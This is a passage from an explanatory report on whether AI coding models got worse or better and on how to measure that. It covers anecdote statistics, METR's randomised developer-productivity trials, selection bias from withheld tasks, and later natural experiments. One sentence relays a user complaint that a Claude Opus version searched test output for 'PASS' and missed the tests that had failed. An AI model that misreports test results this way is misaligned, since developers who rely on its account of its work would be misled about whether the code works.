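OpenAI has had similar trouble. On 15 May 2026, after complaints about GPT-5.5, its chief executive, Altman (2026), praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when a user just "got used to the current level of magic". OpenAI applied a fix that night, according to the status notices in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a second-hand account, attributes the problem to two bugs from the previous 48 hours. Users getting used to a model surely explains some complaints,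 but apparently not all the ones Altman was replying to.

### Why one person's comparison is weak

A model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, at a low-randomness setting. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs, and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, which is clearly more than the noise. A developer who tries a task once in March and once in June has no measure of this noise. A coding agent also makes many choices in a row, and a different choice early on can change the rest of the attempt.

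Luck is especially misleading after a good start. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user recalls that the model worked "incredibly effectively" in its first days and then seemed to have been downgraded. Suppose that 1,000 people each give an unchanged model three tasks, and that it succeeds on 60% of tasks. About 216 of them will see it succeed on all three and may well be amazed. Only about 47 of those 216 will see it succeed on all of their next three tasks. The other 169 will get worse results than before, even though the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.5 does seem to have had a fault that month, so the forum user may have been right, but the same impression would have been common without one.

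The work changes too. An agent that builds a small app in its first week may be editing a far larger and messier one by its eighth, so the same model is doing harder tasks. The user also learns which requests it handles well and how to phrase them, which makes the model look better. These two effects could roughly cancel out, or they could make the model seem, convincingly, to have improved or declined. The comparison also relies on memory, and developers can misjudge even how fast they are working.

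Users can mistake a change in how a model is run for a new model. In June 2026, Digital Today reported that some GPT-5.5 Pro subscribers were getting better web designs and 3D games, and that people suspected OpenAI of secretly testing GPT-5.6 on them. But some tasks that used to take about ten minutes were now taking more than an hour, so the improvement might have come from giving GPT-5.5 Pro more time to think. A larger thinking budget similarly let Opus 4.5 solve a hiring problem it had failed.

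Reports also depend on who chooses to post, and few people post that a tool worked about as well as it did last week. Walker's *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (2026) describes a poll by the website Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Google's Gemini had got worse. The site ran the poll after reporting on Reddit threads that called Gemini "dumber", and readers with a grievance had more reason to vote. The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) is even more selective. It collects two days of complaints about new models from the forum Hacker News, for a site that exists to document AI's downsides. One specific complaint is that a version of Claude Opus searched the output of a test run for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that had failed. That is worth investigating, but a collection of such complaints can't show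 how often the fault occurs.

### How much one report is worth

A developer might report that a model failed a task last month and passed a similar one this month. If the model is unchanged and succeeds on 60% of such tasks, the chance of this result is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If its success rate rose from 30% to 80%, the chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The result is therefore about 2.3 times as likely if the model improved this much as it is if the model did not change.

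| Last month, then this month | Chance if unchanged at 60% | Chance if improved from 30% to 80% | Improved ÷ unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, then passed | 24% | 56% | 2.3 |
| Passed, then failed | 24% | 6% | 0.25 |
| Passed both times | 36% | 24% | 0.67 |
| Failed both times | 16% | 14% | 0.88 |

A reader who had put the chance of such an improvement at 10% should now put it at about 21%. The report is therefore weak evidence, and even the 2.3 to 1 ratio assumes an enormous improvement. If the pass rate rose from 60% to 70%, the chance of "failed, then passed" would be 28%, against 24% for no change, which would make the report nearly worthless as evidence.

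Several reports can add up to strong evidence if they are independent and nobody has picked them for their result. If three randomly chosen developers all saw a failure turn into a success, that 10% would rise to nearly 60%. The experiences in the two bottom rows count slightly against improvement, but people rarely write about them. Anyone who multiplies the 2.3s and leaves out the uneventful cases can make an improvement look likely even when there was none.

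If 1,000 users each try one task a month on a model that hasn't changed, about 240 will see an apparent improvement from one month to the next, and about 240 will see an apparent decline. If one in ten of the disappointed users and one in thirty of the pleased ones post about it, they will post about 24 complaints and eight compliments.

### What a proper comparison takes

How many tasks a fair test of two versions needs depends on the size of the change one hopes to find. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent tasks needed for each version is then roughly

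*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 60% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 tasks per version. Because it divides by the square of the difference, small changes take many more tasks to detect. Anthropic eventually found that its instruction to be brief had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% this way would take about 4,200 tasks per version.

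Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both. The comparison then depends only on the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the new version alone solves 15% of the tasks and the old version alone solves 5%, about 155 shared tasks are enough to detect the same ten-point rise. Running a single task 350 times would only show how the versions compare on that task.

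*A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* tested GPT-5.5 on the same 21 tasks twice. The model solved 19 on 5 May 2026 and 18 on 18 May. In the second run, fewer solutions were equivalent to the human one, but code quality was rated slightly higher. Repeating the same tasks gives much better evidence than comparing the model with a memory of last month, but a sample of 21 would reliably reveal only a large fall, roughly from 90% to 55%. The dates are a bigger problem, because OpenAI had declared the incident over on 17 May, so the second run could not have caught a fault that was present on the 15th and gone by the 18th.

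In *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions* (2026), a developer compares code changes by different GPT-5 models and finds one set clearly more thorough "five times in a row". If the models were equally good, the chance of a particular one winning all five times would be 1 in 32, but this calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that the judge doesn't know which model wrote what. The developer rightly calls the evidence anecdotal and heavily tied to one codebase.

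Most users can't run a proper comparison once they suspect a model has changed, because the old version may be gone. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. A team that wants to know whether its tools are changing has to save a set of its own tasks, with results and settings, before anything seems wrong. It also has to replace tasks that become too easy to show differences between versions.

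### What an anecdote can prove

One verified fix disproves the claim that no model can fix a certain kind of bug, provided the check was real and the user didn't supply the hard part. Even so, such successes may be rare. If 100 people try a task on which a model succeeds 2% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will have a success to post.

A single report can also be strong evidence of a fault if the symptom almost never occurs in a healthy system. A bad function is weak evidence because healthy models occasionally write one, but a single screenshot of Thai characters in the middle of an English answer would justify looking for a bug.

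Users can notice faults that a benchmark misses because a fault that is rare overall can affect one user's entire session. Suppose Claude's routing bug cut success from 60% to 30% on the requests it hit. A developer stuck on the wrong server would have seen the success rate halve for the whole session. But with 16% of requests affected, overall success would have fallen only to about 55%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop would take some 1,700 tasks per version. When the bug affected only 0.8% of requests, as it did originally, detecting it would have taken more than 600,000.

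A large number of complaints doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse, since people also complain about models that haven't changed. A company has to know how many complaints it gets in a normal week and look for a sudden rise or a detail that many of them share. On 29 August 2025, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing bug much worse, and negative reports about Claude jumped the same day. Anthropic did not connect the two at first. Complaints are also less independent than they look, because someone who has just read that a model is "nerfed" will take the next ordinary failure as confirmation.

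A report is most useful when other people can reproduce what it describes. In October 2025, after complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Tibo (2025) wrote on behalf of the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it had found no single large fault, only shifts in behaviour and some smaller problems. One fault that had shipped on 1 October remained after that investigation. It came from a security measure that ran whenever the program started. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes reporting this fault on 8 January 2026 with its cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements of its effect. The fix came the next day.

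## A 2025 trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR, a non-profit that researches what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affected the time experienced developers took to complete tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. When asked, the developers estimated that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

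### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were experienced programmers on open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, in nearly all cases by a simulated coin flip. Because the tasks were already defined, developers could not look more productive by splitting one task into several.

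The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On the tasks that allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, which wrongly treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. Nobody can know how long it would have taken with AI, but random assignment makes the tasks done with and without AI similar on average, so researchers can compare their times.

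Developers recorded their own working time, including changes that reviewers asked for but not the wait for a review. The trial found self-estimates unreliable, but noting how long a job took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken in other circumstances. METR also checked the reports against the length of the developers' screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by the reports and 25% by the recordings.

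By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly bigger. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this by fitting the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives a 19% increase. The raw averages differ by 34%, so the correction reduced the estimated increase.

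METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

| | Change in time | Hours for a task that takes 10 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | -39% | 6.1 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | -38% | 6.2 |
| Developers' forecast | -24% | 7.6 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% | 8.0 |
| Measured | +19% | 11.9 |

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the measured change as +2% to +39%, or 10.2 to 13.9 hours on the same task.

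The developers had logged their own hours, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who spent 11.9 hours on a job and thought AI had cut the time by 20% must have assumed it would otherwise have taken nearly 15 hours.

### What may have slowed them down

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed 84 of those hours, after removing recordings with technical faults, cheating or times that didn't match the developer's report. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the model (about 4% of their time) and checked or cleaned up its output (about 9%). They also spent slightly more time idle. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for long tasks.

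Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to add.
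- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

The developers' optimism matters because AI use was optional, and anyone who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, recommends setting a firm limit on time spent with a model, according to The Decoder (2025).

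The evidence for ten other explanations was unclear. Some developers said being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI, but those who said they used it normally were slowed down too. Developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the expected size of the task, which might mean they did more than the task required. However, that difference could be due to chance, and longer code may do no more than shorter code.

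Developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. However, the developers did not describe the tool as slower, even though a slower tool can still be worth using if it leaves people less tired.

The researchers found evidence against the remaining six explanations, which included outdated models, an unfamiliar editor, cheating and unfinished tasks. They saw forbidden use of AI in only three of 54 recordings, for example, and developers who finished every assigned task still showed a slowdown of 21%. Many of these checks compare small groups, and the researchers call the analysis of causes speculative.

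### Four objections

Sixteen developers are too few to represent the profession, and Becker and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The small sample matters less for the comparison, because each developer worked both with and without AI, so a slow developer would lengthen the times in both conditions. But the lower end of the interval is only just above zero, and the interval widened somewhat when the researchers also allowed for chance in which developers took part. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore moderate, while the evidence that they overestimated its help is much stronger. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, a 10-hour task would take 10.2 hours with AI, rather than the 8 hours implied by the developers' estimates.

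A more popular objection is that the developers had too little practice. Willison (2025) points out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suggests that they were still on a steep learning curve. Only one participant appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, and that person worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found speedups among developers who had no more experience than these. He added that heavy users might get worse at programming without AI, which would make the tools look more helpful than they are.

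The trial gives little sign of a learning curve over the first 50 hours. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI hardly changed the result. After publication, a second participant told METR they had more than 100 hours of experience with Cursor, not the lower figure first reported. This developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours changes the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, and Rush agrees that the trial doesn't answer this question.

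Others object that the developers knew their code unusually well. They are right that the result may not apply to newcomers or to small new projects, and the researchers give the same warning. Within the trial, AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project's history) thought that AI had saved three hours, though this self-estimate may also be too high.

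The tools in the trial are also out of date, so its 19% figure is no guide to how coding agents affect their users' speed in late 2026. Platformer notes that such studies lag far behind AI development, and most of the tasks in this one date from February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. METR's later trial found signs of a speedup, though it also had serious problems.

The finding about self-estimates does not go out of date in the same way, because a better model doesn't make developers better at estimating how long the work would take without it. However, they may less often be wrong about whether the tool sped them up or slowed them down. If a tool halves the time a job takes, a developer can badly misjudge how much time it saved and still be right that it saved some.

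### Whether the gap recurs

Few researchers have tested this again. In its report on a survey it ran in early 2026, METR (2026) said its own trial was the only study it knew of that had compared survey answers with the results of a field experiment (one that uses people's real work) for the same people and the same measure. In an earlier laboratory comparison, participants made the opposite mistake.

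In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated their gain at only about 35%, so developers evidently don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. The task was small, self-contained and new to them, almost the opposite of METR's setting.

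Reviews of the research do find that people's perceptions of AI's effect on productivity tend to be more positive than objective measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) collected 167 results from studies of AI assistants and developers' productivity. Of the results based on perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The true difference could be smaller or larger, because many surveys ask only whether people agree that AI made them more productive, and someone who disagrees may have noticed no change or a loss. Several results also came from the same studies, so Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical test as exploratory.

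*Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest gains, which come from developers and vendors, and the lowest, which come from independent measurement. Most of these figures describe different people using different tools on different tasks, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with misjudgement.

People's perceptions of change can also match the records. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. Activity logs showed the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. This supports the respondents' belief that something had changed, but an increase in typing doesn't show that they finished their work sooner.

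In METR's 2026 survey, seven people valued their work with AI at ten or more times what it would be worth without it, on at least two measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

One possible reason for such mistakes is that people confuse effort with time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that a task done with AI can feel effortless even when it takes a long time, so the user assumes that AI saved time too. This fits the METR participants who found the work easier, though others in the trial noticed no difference in effort.

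Expectations may also contribute. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people clicked back and forth between two targets, sometimes wrongly believing that an AI was helping them. They expected the sham AI to improve their performance, but it didn't, and none of them suspected a trick. Clicking on targets is very different from programming, but the experiment shows that an AI label alone can raise expectations.

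Satisfaction is an even worse substitute for measuring time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers and found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, yet about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied even though they estimated that they saved only 30 minutes a week. They may have liked the tool for reasons other than speed.

Developers are better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging how much it helps overall. In METR's trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI (1 would be a perfect correlation). AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how people judge their own understanding. Those who thought they understood their AI-assisted code better scored higher on questions about it.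 Such a correlation can exist even if everyone's estimate is too high, so a developer's opinion about where to use AI may be worth following even when their estimate of hours saved is wrong.

### How people stretched the result

METR expected people to read too much into the trial. In a note on how it presented the result, METR says it considered leading with the message that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI", which it thought was more robust than the slowdown and more likely to hold in other settings. But it was confident that it had measured a real slowdown, and playing that down would have meant trusting its own views about AI over its data. So it put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and added details about the developers and projects to limit misreadings.

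Those details were easily lost when people described the trial. The blog post *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) quotes METR's description of the result as a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". It then quotes a comment by Thomas Claburn that AI tools had "hinder[ed] developers", with no mention of which tools or which developers. Some later retellings date the finding to 2026, which makes it look like a measurement of much newer models.

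In *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting*, AlgeriaTech says that METR's measurement appears to directly contradict a survey of 50,000 workers, in which 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive than their peers. But the workers were comparing themselves with colleagues, while METR compared the same developers' work with and without AI. The workers could therefore be right even if AI had slowed every developer in the trial. METR estimated that a quarter of its participants, four people, worked faster with AI, so the trial doesn't prove that every developer who reports a gain is mistaken.

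Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake by citing METR's 2026 survey as if it overturned the trial. AI tools had improved a great deal by then, and the respondents may well have been working faster. But the survey relies on self-reports, and the trial had shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial.

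## The follow-up trial and the developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see how the effect of AI on developers was changing as the tools improved. Its first trial had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers did not want to take part if it meant working without AI.

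The follow-up trial used almost the same method as the first. Ten of the 16 original participants returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. According to METR (2026), the 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| | Change in time | 95% confidence interval | Hours for a task that takes 10 without AI |
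|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 11.9 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% | 8.2 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% | 9.6 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result shows that AI saved time. The evidence that something had changed since the first trial is stronger. With AI, the same ten-hour task took 11.9 hours in the first trial and 8.2 hours among the returning developers in the second, a fall of about 31%, with a rough interval of 5% to 50%. But this compares all 16 original developers with the ten who returned, and those ten may have been the ones who worked best with AI, or worst.

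The change may also have little to do with better tools. A reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies from one trial to the next as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeats of the trial could give anything from -55% to +193%, even with no progress in AI. That range is probably too wide for a repeat by the same team with many of the same people, but it is still a good reason not to read the table as a record of how fast the tools improved.

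The new recruits' small saving is a little surprising, because some of them worked on smaller, newer projects, where AI should have helped more than in the huge, familiar codebases of the first trial. However, the gap between -4% and -18% could easily be due to chance.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts claiming that the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten people, its interval includes a slowdown, and METR warned against relying on it. Bowley's own explanation, that developers "won't work without it", is also overstated, since 57 of them did work without AI.

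### The work that never entered the trial

Developers who expected a lot from AI had a good reason not to join the trial, because random assignment would bar them from using it on about half of their tasks. METR offered $50 an hour for work the developers had chosen themselves, but a growing share still said they would not want to do half of it without AI.

Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, even though, at the trial's hourly rate, doing such a task without AI would have paid $1,000 instead of $100.

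METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial and less in the follow-up. It thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but that the pay cut probably contributed. No one can separate the two causes with these data, because the pay and the tools changed together.

METR names several other problems that it considers less serious. The table gives the direction in which each one likely biases the result. METR states a direction only for the missing developers and tasks, and the other directions follow from how the trial counted time.

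| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI decline to join | Too small |
| Developers hold back tasks that suit AI | Too small |
| Lower pay makes it easier to refuse or hold back | Probably too small |
| Developers leave some no-AI tasks unfinished | Probably too small |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Could go either way |
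| Finished work differs in quality | Could go either way |
| Developers choose different kinds of task when they have AI | Unclear, and time saved may overstate the benefit |

Unfinished tasks can bias the trial's estimate because it can only compare completion times for finished tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers working without AI tend to finish the short tasks and abandon the long ones, the average time without AI comes out too low, and AI seems to save less time than it does.

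Running several agents at once makes "time spent" hard to define. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour, each on a different task, could record three hours in total or one. Recording three makes AI look slow, so one is fairer, but only if the developer includes the minutes lost switching between tasks and remembering what each agent was doing.

Differences in quality also make the time savings hard to measure. Some developers told METR that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they had AI, or that the code itself was better or worse. Leaving out tests may save an hour now but add more than an hour of work later. An agent that adds good tests without being asked may have saved time that the trial didn't measure.

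The last row of the table involves the difference between speed and value, which METR later tried to separate in its survey. If a developer asks an agent for a small charting tool that would take ten hours to build by hand, and gets it in one, the agent has nominally saved nine hours. But nobody would have spent ten hours on that tool, so the benefit is whatever the tool is worth, which may be very little.

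METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the effect for these developers, and believes they were working faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. It also calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". That may well be true, but the conclusion depends on the judgement that the missing work would have shown larger savings, because the measured savings alone could be due to chance.

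### What withheld tasks do to the average

To see how large this distortion can be, suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour (10%) on each of 60 tasks and eight hours (80%) on each of the other 40. The true saving is therefore 60 + 320 = 380 hours out of 1,000, or 38%. The developers know roughly which tasks suit AI, and they keep some of those 40 out of the trial.

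| Share of the 40 tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours saved with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 380 | 38% |
| A quarter | 90 | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| Half | 80 | 800 | 220 | 27.5% |
| All | 60 | 600 | 60 | 10% |

Random assignment works perfectly in every row, so even the last row gives the right answer for the 60 tasks that entered the trial. But random assignment can't make those 60 resemble the 40 that stayed out. A trial of 10,000 tasks selected in the same way would only produce a much narrower confidence interval around the same wrong answer of 10%.

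METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would put its trial nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But the loss also depends on how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. The developer who avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it would have saved 90% of the time on them.

The same mechanism affects what developers say about AI in public. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic each face these 100 tasks. The enthusiast gives AI the 40 that suit it, does the rest by hand, and reports that AI cuts the time by 80%. The sceptic tries AI on a few of the other 60, saves about an hour on each, decides it isn't worth the trouble, and stops using it.

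Neither the enthusiast nor the sceptic has measured the 38%. The enthusiast's total working time has fallen by 32%, from 1,000 hours to 680, which is much less than the 80% reduction they see when using the tool. The sceptic has missed out on a large time saving without seeing any evidence of it.

Selection therefore makes trials understate AI's benefits and enthusiasts' accounts overstate them. A trial like METR's loses the tasks on which AI helps most, while enthusiasts mainly describe those tasks. Their accounts are even more extreme because people tend to post only about striking results. A trial that finds a 10% gain and a user who reports 80% may seem to contradict each other because each leaves out part of the same work.

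### How much the developers differed

If AI helps some people and tasks far more than others, the trial's result depends heavily on which ones are missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in the data METR released and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

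This fits METR's explanation, since developers were holding back tasks of the first kind. But the evidence is weak. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and favoured one that gave a large difference, and the analysis includes no margins of error. Tasks with an expected saving of an hour also tend to be long, so the 12% may reflect their length as much as how well they suit AI.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a saving of 25%. The method pulls each estimate towards the group average, so the largest is less likely to be due to luck. But some developers in the trial claimed much larger savings. They may have been exaggerating, as developers in the first trial did, or thinking of work they had kept out of the trial.

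TFD then roughly adjusts for the missing tasks and developers. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that AI would have saved seven percentage points more on the missing tasks (the gap between 12% and 5%), and that the missing developers resembled the top developer, who had a 25% saving. Adjusting only for the missing tasks gives a saving of about 10%. The same adjustment gives about 28% for people like the top developer. The average of the two is roughly 20%.

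TFD chose these values to lean towards large savings and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The assumption that half of the tasks were missing is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% was the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. But the missing tasks may also have been unlike any in the data. If many of them offered savings of 80% or 90%, adding seven points would be far too little. The true figure could be above or below 20%, and more analysis of the same data is unlikely to settle which.

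### Other ways to run the trial

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, might persuade more developers to accept random assignment, but they would have less room for tasks that take weeks.

Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each one does all their work either with AI or without it. Participants then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But developers who dislike working without AI have even more reason to refuse to take part, since they might have to do all their work without it. Such a trial also needs many more people, because it can't compare the same developer's work with and without AI, and differences in skill between the two groups add a lot of noise.

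Researchers can reduce refusals by recruiting people who don't use the tool yet. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes one such trial, which began in March 2026. The researchers recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

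Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the second result may change. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests. In the group that received Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered a coding agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one. Because it excluded everyone who had already adopted the tools, it also provides little evidence about enthusiasts, the people METR was losing.

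METR can also study records of ordinary work, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to see whether they could give an upper limit on the productivity gain. An upper limit is a sensible goal because transcripts contain only the work that people chose to give the agent. In the invented example, the transcripts would show the enthusiast's 80%.

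Giving every developer the same task removes their choice of task but makes the study somewhat less realistic. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, describes this trade-off in earlier research. Controlled experiments can establish cause and effect, but their tasks vary in how closely they resemble real work. Studies that let developers bring their own work are more realistic but usually small. One had 19 participants, and METR's first trial had 16.

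### Two models and one task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud with a fixed task and no group working without AI. Participants had to speed up a model fine-tuning script as much as possible. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active human time.

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. They were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4), taking about 45% less time. This ratio compares how quickly people worked, not how fast their scripts ran. It also applies only to that level of performance, and might be different at the level Opus 4.6 users had reached after two hours.

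This design avoids most of what went wrong in the second trial. Enthusiasts have little reason to refuse to take part, because everyone gets a capable model, and nobody can hold back a task. Every finished script is judged by its speed, so a participant can't appear to work faster by doing a worse job. Counting only active human time also clears up some of the confusion about agents that run in the background, although someone still has to decide whether glancing at an agent's progress counts as active.

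The pilot therefore can't show how either model compares with working without AI. The table below uses the pilot's two times and three invented times for a person working without AI.

| Hours without AI (invented) | Change in time with Opus 4.6 (8 hours) | Change in time with Fable 5 (4.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | -60% | -78% |
| 8 | 0% | -45% |
| 4 | +100% | +10% |

The speed-up from one model to the other is 1.8 times in every row. The last row is hard to believe for late 2026, but the pilot alone can't rule it out. Multiplying 1.8 by a figure from METR's earlier trials wouldn't provide the missing information either, because the people in those trials were doing different work.

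A single task is also a narrow basis for comparing two models. After each change to the script, an agent can run it, see how long it took and try again, much as Claude could count cycles in Anthropic's hiring test. Most programming work has no such number to optimize. Fable 5's lead could be much smaller on a vague bug report, where the hard part is finding out what the user meant. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, with less review than its full studies receive.

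The newer model, Fable 5, showed no clear advantage when developers used it on their own work. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, a US export control directive cut off all access to it until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the interruption as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. It compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5, most of whose work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, with 8,908 who had never used it. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from -1.4 to +4.3.

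These results conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the gap between it and Fable 5 was probably smaller. Hua also measured whether pull requests were merged, not how long they took. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were being merged before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise, and finishing the same pull request in half the time would not have changed it. After access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, which would dilute any effect it had.

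Hua's main explanation is that developers were giving their agents only work that the older model could already do. A stronger model would then make little difference until people gave it harder tasks. Hua looked for a shift to harder tasks after other model upgrades in 2026 and found no sign of one in the length of the pull request descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features. However, those comparisons covered only the first week after each release.

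## Firms where more code did not mean more finished software

Hua counted merged pull requests, but a merged change isn't yet a feature that customers can use. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a feature in two days instead of four. The pull request then waits nine days for a reviewer, goes back for corrections and misses that month's release. The developer says that AI has doubled their coding speed. Their manager, who counts features released per quarter, says that AI has made no difference. Both can be right because they are counting different things, whereas the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

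Two teams of economists have studied how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. One looked at companies, and the other at developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

### How to compare firms that adopted AI at different times

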